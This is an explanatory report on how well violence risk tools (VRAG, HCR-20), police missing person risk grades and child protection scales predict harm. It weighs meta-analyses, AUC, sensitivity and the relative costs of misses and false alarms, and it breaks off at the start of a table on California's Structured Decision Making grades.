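The VRAG's designers studied men from a maximum-security psychiatric hospital in Ontario, Canada, and kept the twelve characteristics that best predicted new violence. The evaluator scores these characteristics, which cover the man and the offence that led to the assessment.

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Lived with both biological parents until 16 | −2 if yes, +3 if no |
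| Trouble at elementary school | −1 (none) to +5 (severe) |
| Alcohol problems | −1 (none) to +2 |
| Marriage | −2 if ever married, +1 if never |
| Earlier non-violent offences | −2 (none) to +3 |
| Failure on an earlier conditional release | 0 if no, +3 if yes |
| Age at the offence | −5 (39 or older) to +2 (26 or younger) |
| Injury to the victim | −2 (death) to +2 (slight or none) |
| Female victim | −1 if yes, +1 if no |
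| Personality disorder | −2 if no, +3 if yes |
| Schizophrenia | −3 if yes, +1 if no |
| Score on the Psychopathy Checklist | −5 to +12 |

Totals on the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) run from −26 to +38. On the form that the State of Tennessee uses, evaluators list the items they scored as 0 for lack of information. Each unknown item therefore pulls the total towards zero, near the middle of the scale. The 2013 revision still has twelve items, and an assessment takes one to four hours, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Violence Risk Appraisal Guide Revised (VRAG-R)*.

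Some of the points look counterintuitive. A man who killed his victim scores four points lower than one whose victim was barely hurt, and a man with schizophrenia scores four points lower than one without it. This is because killers and patients with schizophrenia in the Ontario sample were less often violent again than the other men. That is a sound basis for predicting violence of any kind, but the points do not indicate which men would kill, because the designers did not build them to predict killing.

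The evaluator looks up the total in a table. The rates below come from Dustin MacDonald, a practitioner who reprints the manual's figures online. The second column shows how many men each seven-year rate is based on.

| Total score | Men | Violent within 7 years | Violent within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −22 or lower | 11 | 0% | 8% |
| −21 to −15 | 71 | 8% | 10% |
| −14 to −8 | 101 | 12% | 24% |
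| −7 to −1 | 111 | 17% | 31% |
| 0 to 6 | 116 | 35% | 48% |
| 7 to 13 | 96 | 44% | 58% |
| 14 to 20 | 74 | 55% | 64% |
| 21 to 27 | 29 | 76% | 82% |
| 28 or higher | 9 | 100% | 100% |

The rates rise steadily with the score, so the tool clearly separates higher-risk men from lower-risk men. How many violent men it misses depends on the cutoff the agency chooses. MacDonald classes scores of 14 or more as high risk and −8 or less as low. Of the 192 men who were violent within seven years, 72 had a high score, 102 a medium score and 18 a low one. An agency that responded only to high scores would have missed 120 of the 192. If it had also responded to medium scores, it would have missed only 18, but it would have had to respond to 435 of the 618 men. These figures make the tool look more accurate than it is, because its designers chose the items to fit these same men.

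### The HCR-20: twenty factors and a final judgment

Most of the HCR-20 studies used version 2, from 1997. Ten of its factors concern the person's history: previous violence, a young age at the first violent incident, unstable relationships, employment problems, substance use, major mental illness, psychopathy, early maladjustment, personality disorder, and failure under earlier supervision. Five concern the person's present clinical state: lack of insight, negative attitudes, active symptoms, impulsivity, and a poor response to treatment. The last five concern the future: unrealistic plans, destabilizing surroundings, lack of personal support, failure to comply with treatment, and stress. The 2013 version, which Daniel's psychiatrist used, merges some of these factors and makes violent thoughts or intentions a separate factor.

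The assessor rates each HCR-20 factor 0 if it is absent, 1 if it is possibly or partly present, and 2 if it is definitely present. She then grades the person's risk low, moderate or high, according to how likely violence is and how much intervention the case needs. Researchers often also add up the ratings, for a total between 0 and 40. This turns the HCR-20 into a simple actuarial tool and lets them test whether the assessor's final judgment predicts violence better than the total.

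*Evaluation of a Model of Violence Risk Assessment Among Forensic Psychiatric Patients* (Douglas, Ogloff and Hart, 2003) compared risk grades with later violence in 100 patients who had been found not guilty because of a mental disorder and released from hospital in 1996 and 1997. Two trained graduate students graded the patients from their files. Other researchers, who did not know the grades, searched criminal records and outpatient notes for later violence, including threats. Over an average of three and a half years, 22 patients were violent.

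Both students graded 50 of the patients. They gave the same final grade to 35, and one never chose low where the other chose high. They agreed much less on some individual factors. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, most of the historical factors scored 0.7 or more, but none of the clinical ones did. The factors about the future scored between 0.01 and 0.54, with stress the lowest. It is hard to tell from a file how much stress a patient will face after release, and an interview would probably help.

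The final grades had an AUC between 0.68 and 0.74, depending on the kind of violence. Adding the final grade to a model based on the scores for the three groups of factors clearly improved the model, and the grade was more strongly related to violence than any of the scores. This is direct evidence against the worry that judgment only adds noise to a good list. But it comes from 22 violent patients and two raters, and Douglas and Hart helped to write the HCR-20.

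### Tools against unaided judgment

Until recently, the case for using any risk tool was weaker than it looked. In 2021 Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined the systematic reviews behind it and found that none had directly compared risk tools with unstructured judgments. Two thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had serious flaws. Many had used legal or administrative decisions in place of clinicians' judgments, though a parole board may release someone for reasons unrelated to risk.

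The same group then made the missing comparison in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025), a preregistered meta-analysis of 31 studies with 45,673 risk judgments. The tools' total scores predicted violent, sexual and general offending better than unaided judgments did. The result held after the researchers allowed for weak studies, and across different populations, settings and outcome measures.

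This is the best evidence that professionals should use a tool. But the comparison was with total scores, so it supports using a list of risk factors and adding up the scores. It does not show that an SPJ assessor's final grade is more accurate than an unaided colleague's. That has to be inferred from studies that compare final grades with scores.

### Scores against final grades

The first broad comparison of actuarial tools and SPJ was a doctoral thesis at Simon Fraser University in Canada. Guy (2008), in *Performance indicators of the structured professional judgment approach for assessing risk*, collected 113 publications and theses and found 44 samples in which researchers had tried both approaches on the same people. Neither approach was distinctly better. Chevalier (2017), in *The association between structured professional judgment measure total scores and summary risk*, reports average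 AUCs from Guy's review of 0.71 for SPJ and 0.68 for actuarial tools, but points out that Guy had averaged the final grades with the summed scores, so strong results for the summed scores could have masked weak results for the final grades.

Chevalier analyzed the final grades and the summed scores separately. She wrote to researchers for unpublished figures and assembled 69 samples with 10,871 people. The final grades had an average AUC of 0.701, and the summed scores had an average of 0.698. The difference was statistically significant in only 8 of the 69 samples.

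She also put the total score and the final grade in one model, where the grade had an odds ratio of 1.96. If two people have the same total score but the assessor grades one of them a step higher, that person's odds of violence are about twice as high. If the lower-graded person's risk is 20%, the other's is about 33%. The assessor's judgment seems to add information that the total score leaves out. The two measures can still have the same AUC because the grade has only three levels and loses much of the detail in a 40-point score. An agency that records both should do better than one that relies on either alone.

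The result is less certain for some tools and harms. Chevalier notes that several HCR-20 studies had found this added value, but several studies of the SAVRY, an SPJ tool for young people, had found none. An earlier review of sexual reoffending, by Hanson and Morton-Bourgon, found that final judgments predicted less well than scores. The effect was 0.67 for actuarial tools and 0.66 for the summed score of an SPJ tool, but only 0.46 for that tool's final grade, which is roughly a drop in AUC from 0.68 to 0.63.

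Fazel and colleagues' 2012 review covered 73 samples with 24,827 people. Palo Alto University reports that actuarial and SPJ tools did not differ significantly in accuracy. Of the people flagged by tools for predicting violence, 41% went on to be violent, compared with 9% of those not flagged.

The 2023 review by Ogonah and colleagues is narrower but stricter about independence. For violent reoffending, it pooled only studies that had at least 100 patients and no author who had helped design the tool.

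| Tool | Studies pooled | AUC for violent reoffending | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten historical factors of the HCR-20 alone | 3 | 0.72 | 0.65–0.79 |
| HCR-20, version 2 | 9 | 0.69 | 0.65–0.72 |
| VRAG | 4 | 0.69 | 0.63–0.75 |
| Static-99 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.53–0.73 |

The intervals overlap too much to rank these tools. The Static-99's lower figure is expected because it was designed for sexual offending. The top row matters more because the ten historical factors did at least as well as all twenty, so the ten factors that staff can change added nothing measurable to the forecast. The reviewers found too little research on the current HCR-20 to pool. They rated 49 of the 50 studies in the wider review at high risk of bias, mostly because of the studies' data analysis.

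### One AUC, different misses

These AUCs are close, but they don't show which method misses fewer violent people. For example, two methods might only sort people into flagged and unflagged. Method A flags 80% of the violent people and wrongly flags 40% of the others, while Method B flags 50% of the violent people and wrongly flags 10% of the others. With only two categories, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so it is 0.70 for both methods, even though A misses 20% of the violent people and B misses 50%.

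If an agency applies both methods to 1,000 people, of whom 100 will be violent, Method A misses 20 and raises 360 false alarms, while Method B misses 50 and raises 90. Method A catches 30 more violent people for 270 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if a miss is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. The agency can't tell from the AUC alone which of these methods it has, but most studies report only the AUC. Just 9 of Ogonah and colleagues' 50 studies gave figures such as sensitivity. For violence, sensitivity ranged from 33% to 80%, which means the tools missed between a fifth and two thirds of the patients who became violent.

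Ogonah and colleagues advise hospitals not to use a tool for decisions about length of stay unless studies have shown high sensitivity. This guards against releasing dangerous patients, but a false alarm harms a patient most when it leads to longer detention, so high specificity is at least as important for these decisions.

The AUC also treats all violent people alike, so a man who punches a stranger in a bar counts the same as a man who strangles his wife. Douglas, Ogloff and Hart found similar results for physical violence and for threats, but left open whether these would hold for more serious violence. No single study of this size has enough cases to find out. If 1 in 1,000 released patients killed somebody during the follow-up, the 50 studies in the 2023 review, with 10,460 patients in total, would include about ten killings, spread over 36 tools.

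### What 91% means when the harm is a killing

A negative predictive value of 91% means that 9 of every 100 people whom the tool did not flag went on to be violent. If one in a hundred of those violent people kills, a service that discharges 5,000 unflagged people should expect four or five killings among them. The negative predictive value does not distinguish killings from other violence, so it would still be 91% if there were no killings or twenty.

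If researchers counted only killings, the negative predictive value would be very high but even less informative, because killings are so rare. Buchanan (2008), in *Risk of Violence by Psychiatric Patients*, uses the sensitivity (73%) and specificity (63%) from a VRAG study to calculate how many people a hospital would have to detain to prevent one of them from being violent. The first two rows below use his base rates of 10% and 3.6%. The second rate is the proportion of patients in a large American trial of schizophrenia treatment who committed a serious assault within six months. The third row applies the same sensitivity and specificity to a harm that occurs in one case in a thousand.

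| Base rate | Negative predictive value | Flagged for each true case | Missed, per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95.5% | 5.6 | 270 of 1,000 |
| 3.6% | 98.4% | 15 | 97 of 360 |
| 0.1% | 99.96% | 507 | 2.7 of 10 |

The negative predictive value gets closer to 100% with each row, but the tool misses 27% of true cases in every row. Buchanan calculates that, at a base rate of 3.6%, raising the sensitivity by a fifth would reduce the number of people detained for each true case only from 15 to 13.

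The third row is also optimistic, because it assumes the tool detects killers as well as it detects other violent people. Buchanan gives a reason to doubt that. Past behaviour is the strongest predictor in actuarial tools, so they will never detect most people whose first violent act is still to come. SPJ has the same weakness to the extent that its assessors rely on the ten historical factors. But it lets an assessor act on a threat by someone with a clean record, and if any difference between the methods matters for killings, it is probably this one. No follow-up study has been large enough to measure this difference.

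### Does a group's rate apply to one person?

Scoring has faced a more basic objection in court, where the question is always about one person. Hart, Michie and Cooke called the test results for individuals "virtually meaningless" because the margins of error were so wide. They calculated those margins with a formula for the uncertainty of a proportion, published by the statistician Edwin Wilson in 1927. If a share p of n people were violent, the 95% interval runs between the two values of

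(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

In the VRAG's middle band, 35% of 116 men committed later violence, with a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 44%. Hart and his colleagues recalculated the interval with a sample size of 1, reasoning that a court is assessing one man, and got 3% to 91%.

Mossman and Sellke (2007), in *Avoiding errors about ‘margins of error’*, replied that setting n to 1 makes no sense, because the 35% came from 116 men and the formula needs the number of people behind the estimate. They are right, since with n fixed at 1 the interval would still be 3% to 91% if the designers had followed a million men. They added that a decision-maker needs to know only whether a man's estimated risk is above or below the threshold, not what he will do, and she can judge that from the best estimate for his group.

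Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007), in *Authors' reply*, conceded some of the criticisms but kept their conclusion. They argued that if their intervals were wrong, the real ones were unknown or impossible to calculate, and that a court should not accept a test with an unknown margin of error. Hart and Cooke (2013), in *Another Look at the (Im‐)Precision of Individual Risk Estimates*, used a standard method, logistic regression, on 90 sex offenders. The intervals for individual men again overlapped almost completely.

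Mossman (2015), in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities*, answered with an example in which two sisters inherit nine jars of coins and bet on whether the next penny from a jar was minted in Denver. Mossman chose the number of draws from each jar, and the number of Denver pennies, to match the VRAG's nine bands. The fourth jar has yielded 19 Denver pennies in 111 draws, so about 17 cents is the right price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the next penny comes from Denver. A sister who offers 50 cents will lose money on average. Neither sister knows what the next penny will be, but the 17-cent price already accounts for that uncertainty.

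People in the same risk band can have different individual risks. In *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, Imrey and Dawid (2015) take no side on whether courts should use these tools, but they show that a group's risk is the average of its members' individual risks. A band with a rate of 35% might consist of men who all have a 35% risk, or half might have a risk of 10% and the other half 60%. An assessor who can't tell the two halves apart should act on 35% in either case, but should use any fact that does distinguish them.

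For an agency that fears misses, this matters most in the low bands. A band with a 12% rate of later violence may contain a few men whose own risk is 60%, and the score alone cannot identify them. That is a reason to look for further evidence about people with low scores, but not to discard the scores. It also doesn't show that staff improve the scores they change, which has to be judged from the results of their past changes.

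A stronger objection than Hart's is that a rate from one group may be wrong for another. The 35% comes from men in one Canadian hospital, and a patient leaving a clinic in Denmark decades later has different treatment, supervision and police. In principle, this is easy to check by seeing whether about 35 of every 100 people with such scores in the new group become violent. Statisticians call this calibration, and one of the 50 studies in the 2023 review reported it. An evaluator can therefore say with some confidence that one patient's risk is higher than another's, but with much less confidence that it is 35%.

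### When the designers test their own tool

Palo Alto University also describes a review by Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013), which found a diagnostic odds ratio of 6.2 in studies by the tools' own designers and 3.1 in independent studies. This ratio is the odds that a violent person gets flagged divided by the odds that a harmless person does. If a tool wrongly flags 20% of harmless people, it catches about 61% of violent people at a ratio of 6.2 and about 44% at 3.1. A hospital that trusts the designers' figure would expect to miss 39 of every 100 violent people, but would miss 56 if the independent figure is right.

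None of the 25 studies by a tool's designers or translators disclosed the conflict of interest. Part of the gap between their results and those of other studies may have an innocent explanation. Designers know their tool, train their raters well and follow the manual, so their studies may show how well the tool works when used carefully. They may also leave disappointing results unpublished. The size of the gap is uncertain, because it was clear when the reviewers counted both moderate and high grades as a flag but not when they counted only high grades.

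Whatever the cause, an ordinary hospital should expect the accuracy found in independent studies. Buchanan lists AUCs of 0.75 for the VRAG and 0.76 for the HCR-20 from studies in the 1990s. Ogonah and colleagues pooled independent studies and found 0.69 for both. The populations differ, so the designers' involvement may not account for all of the drop. The drop affects both methods, so it gives no reason to prefer either. The possible effect of designers' involvement does make the study of 100 patients by Douglas, Ogloff and Hart weaker evidence for the final grade than Chevalier's 69 samples.

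### Does SPJ prevent violence as well as predict it?

If the two methods predict about equally well, the choice between them should depend on their other uses. Supporters of SPJ think this settles the matter in its favor, because a VRAG total of 16 gives a nurse no guidance on what to do, whereas an HCR-20 assessment ends with scenarios and a plan. Chevalier quotes the manual's advice that evaluators "need to tell a story about an individual" that explains the violence and so points to ways of preventing it. *HCR-20 (Version 3)*, a Simon Fraser University page by one of the tool's authors, describes it as the most commonly used violence risk tool in the world.

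The follow-up studies give reason to doubt this claim. The plan depends mainly on the clinical and future factors, since nobody can change a patient's history. Douglas, Ogloff and Hart's raters agreed least on those factors, and in the 2023 review they added nothing to the forecast. The review's finding is not conclusive, because observational studies can't distinguish a factor that staff treated successfully from one that never mattered.

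Viljoen, Cochrane and Jonnson reviewed studies of what happens after professionals use a risk tool, and found too little evidence to conclude that tools directly reduce violence or reoffending. Staff did not consistently follow the tools or use them to guide their plans, and they left many of the needs they had identified unaddressed. Tools did more good where the agency introduced them carefully, trained its staff and gave them guidelines on managing risk. Even if an assessor foresees that Daniel will attack his brother, the brother is not protected until someone finds Daniel another address.

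## Missing persons: police grades checked against what happened

Police grade a missing person report at about the time of the first call, and in most cases they find the person within two days. Their records therefore provide a far larger test of human judgment than any follow-up of released patients. In 2023/24 police in England and Wales recorded 378,272 calls related to missing people, according to *Disproportion and Decision*.

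### How officers choose a grade

The College of Policing last updated its guidance in July 2026. Officers can grade a case as low, medium or high risk. They can also grade it as very low risk, agree with the caller to wait a reasonable period, and set a time to review it. They check for factors such as suicidal thoughts, missed medication, bad weather and exploitation. They should avoid calling a missing child "streetwise", because the word suggests the child can cope.

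Until the update, the College of Policing's *Missing persons risk assessment* (2016) also gave officers 14 questions to ask the caller. One was whether the disappearance was out of character. Another was "Are they likely to be hurt or harmed?", which left the forecast to a worried parent or care worker. The College said that these untested questions came from practitioners' experience. The questions in the College's *Initial contact* are more about circumstances, such as whether the person took money or a passport, or had recently been bullied.

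This resembles structured professional judgment but is less structured. An assessor using the HCR-20 rates each of 20 researched factors before she gives a final grade, while a police officer doesn't have to rate any factors, so "guided judgment" describes the police method better. Guidance also helps only officers who know it, and Doyle cites a survey of 215 sergeants in one large force in which almost half felt inadequately trained to assess the risk to missing people.

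The College of Policing advises against numerical scores because a single factor may justify an urgent response. That is a good argument against counting factors and weighting them equally, but it doesn't rule out all scoring, since a formula can give a suicide note enough points to produce a high grade on its own. Determining whether a score would do better than officers requires case records.

### Eleven years of reports in Devon and Cornwall

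*Targeting Missing Persons Most Likely to Come to Harm Among 92,681 Cases* (Doyle and Barnes, 2020) uses the largest set of records. For each report made to Devon and Cornwall Police between April 2008 and March 2019, it compares the first police grade with whether the force recorded harm to the missing person. Harm meant death, suicide, self-harm, mental harm, sexual assault or injury.

| First grade | Came to harm | Did not | Total | Share harmed |
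|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,436 | 11,824 | 13,260 | 10.8% |
| Medium or low | 2,045 | 77,376 | 79,421 | 2.6% |
| Total | 3,481 | 89,200 | 92,681 | 3.8% |

Officers gave a high grade to 41% of the people who came to harm and missed the other 59%. Of the people they graded high, 89% came to no recorded harm. Doyle and Barnes describe the misses as almost six times the rate of correct high grades, but they are comparing percentages of different groups: the 59% of harmed people whom officers missed and the 10.8% of people graded high who came to recorded harm. Among harmed people, there were 1.4 misses for every correct high grade.

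Some of the 2,045 may not have been misses, because a medium grade allows for minor harm. An officer who graded a teenager medium was right if the teenager came home with a sprained wrist. The published counts don't separate minor injuries from suicides.

The medium grade, which covered 70,046 reports (76%), is the weakest part of the system. Doyle later reported that officers had first graded as medium 84% of the children who were harmed, 43% of the adults under 65 and 31% of the older people. Applied to the numbers harmed in each age group, these shares imply that about 2.6% of medium cases and 2.3% of low cases ended in harm. If so, the distinction between medium and low gave officers almost no information about the risk of harm. The same article gives harm rates of 14% for high, 5% for medium and 3% for low, but those rates would mean about 5,600 people were harmed, and the force recorded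 3,481.

### Would it be better to grade nobody high?

Doyle and Barnes conclude that the officers' method is "far less accurate than simply grading all mispers as low risk" ("mispers" is police slang for missing persons). The arithmetic is correct, since the officers' grades were right in 85% of cases and a force that graded nobody high would have been right in 96%. But accuracy treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which hardly anyone believes.

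If each false alarm counts as 1 and each miss as R, the officers' grades have a weighted error total of 11,824 + 2,045R. Grading nobody high would give a total of 3,481R, and grading everyone high would give 89,200 whatever R is.

| Cost ratio (R) | Nobody high | Officers' grades | Everyone high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **3,481** | 13,869 | 89,200 |
| 5 | **17,405** | 22,049 | 89,200 |
| 20 | 69,620 | **52,724** | 89,200 |
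| 100 | 348,100 | 216,324 | **89,200** |

If a miss is R times as bad as a false alarm, using the officers' grades is better than grading no one high when R is above 8.2, because officers raised 8.2 false alarms for each harmed person they graded high. When R is above 38, grading everyone high is better than using the officers' grades, because it would add 38 false alarms for each extra harmed person. So the claim that the grades are worse than useless holds only for someone who thinks a miss is less than about eight times as bad as a false alarm. Philadelphia's administrators chose a ratio of ten for homicide, and many people would choose a higher one.

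A force of about 3,000 officers cannot realistically grade every missing person high risk. Its high-risk cases would rise from about three a day to 23, and the most urgent would have to compete with the rest for the same search teams. Grading everyone high may be reasonable for a smaller group, such as people with dementia. *Missing incidents and the risk of harm in persons living with dementia* covers 1,041 cases from Swedish police records. Police gave 58% of them an urgent response, meaning within 20 minutes. Sixty-one people came to harm, four of whom died. Since 16 people were unharmed for each one who was harmed, an urgent response to every such case would be justified if a miss were more than 16 times as bad as a false alarm.

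The calculation also counts people saved by a fast search as false alarms. If there were 1,000 such people, the grades would have caught 54% of those in danger and would be worth having once R passed 4.4.

### Can a formula do better?

Grading by age alone does surprisingly well on the Devon and Cornwall counts. The force recorded harm in 1.7% of reports about children and 6.8% of reports about adults. A rule that graded every adult high and every child lower would have caught 74% of the harmed people, with 35,504 false alarms. Its total loss would be lower than that of the officers' grades for any R above 21, and lower than that of grading everyone high for any R below 59.

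No police force should adopt the rule, because it would give no urgent search to a missing seven-year-old, and the low rate of harm recorded for children in Devon and Cornwall may come partly from poor records. Police forces that answered freedom of information requests from Missing People had evidence of harm in 6.5% of incidents involving children. That is nearly four times Devon and Cornwall's rate for children and about the same as its rate for adults. Those forces may have counted harm more broadly, but a formula trained on Devon and Cornwall's records would give children low scores either way, because it would be based only on the harm that police wrote down.

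Doyle and Barnes recommended a random forest, the method used in Philadelphia and Durham, and expected much greater precision from it. They had good reason to prefer it to a simple list of points, because a point for "missing before" would mislead officers about one age group or another. Across all ages, people who had been missing before had lower odds of harm than people missing for the first time, but among children alone, their odds were higher. The overall figure hides this pattern because most repeat reports concern children, whose recorded risk is low. Being in care shows the same reversal.

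A factor can be strongly linked to harm and still not be useful by itself. Visually impaired people had three times the odds of harm, but there were only 94 of them, and 10 came to harm out of 3,481. McAuliffe, in a Cambridge thesis on missing children in north-east London, found the same problem when trying to predict missing incidents. Some factors had large odds ratios, but each produced too many false alarms to be used alone.

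*Can harm be predicted?* (Davies and Sidebottom, 2025) tested a statistical model that combined the factors. The data covered 44,294 incidents from two forces in England and Wales between January 2015 and December 2021, of which 1,902 (4%) ended in recorded harm. Ten variables raised the risk significantly, including greater age, being female, suicidal thoughts, mental health concerns and harm during an earlier disappearance. The predictors differed between age groups. On records kept back for testing, the model had an AUC of 0.75, but its recall and precision (positive predictive value) were no better than those of the police grades.

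The result may seem odd, because an AUC of 0.75 is higher than the pooled figures for the VRAG and the HCR-20. The Devon and Cornwall figures help explain it. Officers there gave high grades to 13% of the people who came to no harm. If the scores of harmed and unharmed people follow bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUC of 0.75 and the same number of false alarms would identify 44% of the harmed people, against the officers' 41%, or about 80 more people in eleven years. The comparison is rough because it mixes different forces, but it shows that guided judgment can match a decent formula.

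Meehl's successors would expect a different result, and the data probably explain some of the difference. In Devon and Cornwall the call taker fills in free text as well as yes-or-no boxes. Staff had marked only 57 of 32,708 adults under 65 as suicidal, and 16 of those 57 came to harm. It is hard to believe that only 57 were suicidal in eleven years. An officer who reads the free text can learn of a goodbye message that a formula using only the boxes would miss.

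In *Can police data predict harm?*, Giles, O'Brien and Waring (2026) tested a set of factors called the Harm Vulnerability Framework on 16,454 incidents reported to UK police forces. A high police grade, concern about suicide and harm in an earlier episode all predicted harm to both children and adults. But the factors explained only a modest part of the difference between people who came to harm and those who did not. When the researchers counted each child once, rather than each incident, no factor was significant.

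Davies and Sidebottom suggest that a model could complement the officers' judgment. It could help if it and the officers miss different people, as scores and final grades seem to in Chevalier's figures on violence risk. A force could test this by running a model for a year without showing officers its output, then counting the harmed people whom only the model or only the officers had flagged.

### What officers give weight to

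The police item list is old enough for researchers to have compared it with outcomes. Phoenix and Francis (2022), in *Police risk assessment and case outcomes in missing person investigations*, studied all 4,746 missing person reports to one force in the north of England in 2015. Officers worked from 19 items, including suicide risk, family problems and "other unlisted factors". The researchers examined which items were associated with a high grade, and then which were associated with a harmful outcome.

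Suicide risk multiplied the odds of a high grade by almost 18 but made no difference to the odds of a harmful outcome. Physical or mental illness made no clear difference to the grade but tripled the odds of harm. Phoenix and Francis suggest that officers searched hard for suicidal people and found them in time, so these results don't necessarily show that officers worry about the wrong things. Their definition of harm also affects the result. The force recorded only how each person was found, so the researchers counted death, hospital, abduction and arrest as harmful. Arrests made up 77 of the 146 harmful outcomes, and there is no reason to expect suicide risk to predict arrest.

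The confidence intervals for harm are probably wrong. For each factor, the interval has the same relative width as in the separate analysis of high grades, which would not happen with two different outcomes. The judgments about which factors are significant for harm are therefore probably wrong too.

"Other unlisted factors" more than doubled the odds of both a high grade and harm, so officers seem to notice something real that the list omits. The odds of a high grade were about 30% lower for people who had come to harm in an earlier disappearance, even though two studies, one by Giles and colleagues and one by Davies and Sidebottom, found that earlier harm predicts new harm. Officers may worry less about someone they have already brought home many times. The College of Policing's list of risk factors does not include earlier harm while missing, although officers should consult previous reports.

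Grades may also depend on staffing. Phoenix and Francis cite Eales, who suggests that a case is less likely to get a high grade when the force can't supply the response, and Heaton, who argues that fear of public criticism makes officers use high grades too often. Both could be true at different times. In either case, the recorded grade is partly a decision about resources, and a model trained to reproduce the grades would reproduce the effect of those decisions too.

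### Why most of the dead had a high grade

Missing People's *Information sheet 3* (2022) seems to contradict the Devon and Cornwall figures. The charity reviewed its records of 89 adults who died while missing. Police had graded 71 of them high (80%, although the sheet gives 78%), 14 medium and 4 low. In Devon and Cornwall, only 41% of harmed people had a high grade.

Children account for a good part of the gap. The charity's figures cover only adults, and 84% of the harmed children in Devon and Cornwall had a medium grade. At most about 145 of the 907 harmed children were graded high, so at least 1,290 of the 2,574 harmed adults were. Officers therefore gave a high grade at the start to between 50% and 56% of the harmed adults.

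The timing of the grade accounts for more of the difference. Missing People also examined 18 deaths in Staffordshire Police's records. Officers first graded 11 of these cases (61%) as high risk and raised three more to high while the person was still missing, bringing the share to 78%. With so few deaths, the true share at first report could be anywhere between about 39% and 80%, a range compatible with the figure for harmed adults in Devon and Cornwall.

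Death is also easier to foresee than most other harm. Suicide was the confirmed or suspected cause in 52 of the charity's 89 cases and 12 of Staffordshire's 18, and many of these people had left a note, told someone they wanted to die, or attempted suicide before. Phoenix and Francis's figures show the same pattern within a single force, where the latest grade was high for 12% of the people found under arrest, 23% of those found in hospital and 43% of those found dead.

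The charity's records may exaggerate the share, since police probably tell it more often about cases that already worry them. Police records are less prone to this bias, and their results are less reassuring. In the force Phoenix and Francis studied, the latest grade was high in 6 of 14 deaths, medium in 6 and standard (the force's name for low) in 2. Including Staffordshire's deaths, 12 of the 32 people who died never had a high grade. In 2015 the force also had a separate "absent" category for people who got a lesser response, and they are not in these data. Police abandoned that category in 2017 after criticism that it put children at risk.

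The first grade matters most because it determines who goes out at once. Police may raise a grade later simply because time has passed, and a person who has died stays missing while others come home. Later grades therefore make the officers' predictions look better than they were.

The cost calculation is very different for deaths. In the force Phoenix and Francis studied, there were 73 false alarms for each death graded high risk. National figures give a similar ratio. The UK had 955 deaths in more than 350,000 incidents in 2019/20, and police in England and Wales graded 12% of incidents high. If officers had initially graded 61% of the fatal cases high, as in Staffordshire, there would have been about 71 false alarms for each one. If each false alarm wasted £2,415, which Doyle and Barnes give as the cost of a missing person case, foreseeing one death would cost about £170,000.

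Most people would pay that to save a life, but foreseeing a death doesn't always prevent it. If an urgent response saves one in ten of the people who would otherwise die, each life saved costs about £1.7 million. The true share matters as much as the accuracy of the grade, but nobody can determine it from police records.

The rarity of deaths is also why early studies could not produce a formula. Doyle reports that the largest study before Devon and Cornwall's, by Tarling and Burrows in 2004, had just over 1,000 records, which at the national rate would include about three deaths. In a 2011 study for Missing People, Newiss examined only fatal disappearances, 186 in all, 56 of them suicides. Such a study can describe who dies, but without the cases that ended safely, it can't show how many people with the same signs came home.

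### Harm that police never record

Every figure here for non-fatal harm depends on someone telling the police. Missing People found harm 1.8 times as often in its interviews with returned children as police forces had in their records. It also found evidence of harm in 30 of 199 contacts (15%) with its helpline about missing or returned children. The children in the three groups differ, so the gap does not measure exactly what police fail to record, but children do seem to tell police less.

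If the true number of harmed people in Devon and Cornwall were also 1.8 times the recorded number in every grade, the share of high grades that were false alarms would fall from 89% to 81%. The officers' grades would be the best of the three options when a miss was 4 to 21 times as bad as a false alarm, instead of 8 to 38 times. More unrecorded harm would therefore strengthen the case for urgent responses.

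Hidden harm is probably not spread so evenly. Officers have less reason to question people closely if they never thought them in danger, so more harm may go unrecorded after a low grade. In that case the officers missed more than 59% of the people who came to harm. The charity Missing People objected to reports that some forces might respond less to low-risk cases, citing its 75% figure for harm among missing adults. That figure comes from a small group who agreed to take part in research, so it can't be applied to everyone with a low grade. The objection is still important, because a police force that stops visiting low-risk people when they return will record less harm among them, which will make the policy look safe.

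The College of Policing's *Estimation of risk for missing individuals* describes an attempt to build a structured judgment tool. Nesha Chan, a doctoral researcher at Abertay University in Scotland, began the project in 2023 and was due to finish in September 2025. She reviewed 81 papers, compared people traced alive with people found dead in 21,476 Police Scotland cases, and examined 2,507 of those cases more closely to separate fatal from non-fatal harm. She also surveyed 79 professionals about which factors they thought mattered most. Separating deaths from other harm improves on most of the earlier work. At the UK rate, though, 21,476 cases would include only about 60 deaths. The tool would also still need testing on new cases, with call handlers using it on what they know in the first few minutes.

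## Child protection: scores tested on severe harm and death

Like a police call handler, a social worker who takes a report about a child has only a short account of someone who may be in danger. But social workers have had formal risk tools since the 1980s, and some agencies have since tested programs meant to identify the children most likely to die.

### Checklists and scales

A consensus tool lists the family characteristics that experts consider important. The caseworker rates the family on each one and then judges the overall risk. An actuarial scale instead uses the characteristics most strongly linked to later abuse or neglect in past cases.

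The Washington Assessment of Risk Model (WARM) is a consensus tool that more than 30 American states have adopted, according to Saxena, Repaci and colleagues (2022), in *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*. Caseworkers rate the overall risk from 0 to 5. In Washington State, an investigator must interview the child and the caregiver face to face if the rating is 3 or more. If it is lower, the worker checks earlier reports and contacts people who know the family, but doesn't have to see the child.

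All 58 Californian counties use Structured Decision Making (SDM), a set of forms that includes a family risk assessment. Despite SDM's name, this assessment is actuarial rather than structured professional judgment, because a formula produces the grade, though staff can override it. *Examination of Using Structured Decision Making and Predictive Analytics* (Nash, 2017) lists its inputs as earlier investigations, the current one, and family characteristics such as housing, domestic violence, drug use and the parents' own history of abuse. The grade predicts whether the family will be reported again within 12 to 18 months. Nash, a retired judge who ran Los Angeles County's Office of Child Protection, also gives the results of a 2014 study of Californian families by the tool's developers.

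| SDM risk grade | Investigated again within 18 months | Abuse or neglect confirmed | Child removed from home |
|---|---|---|---|
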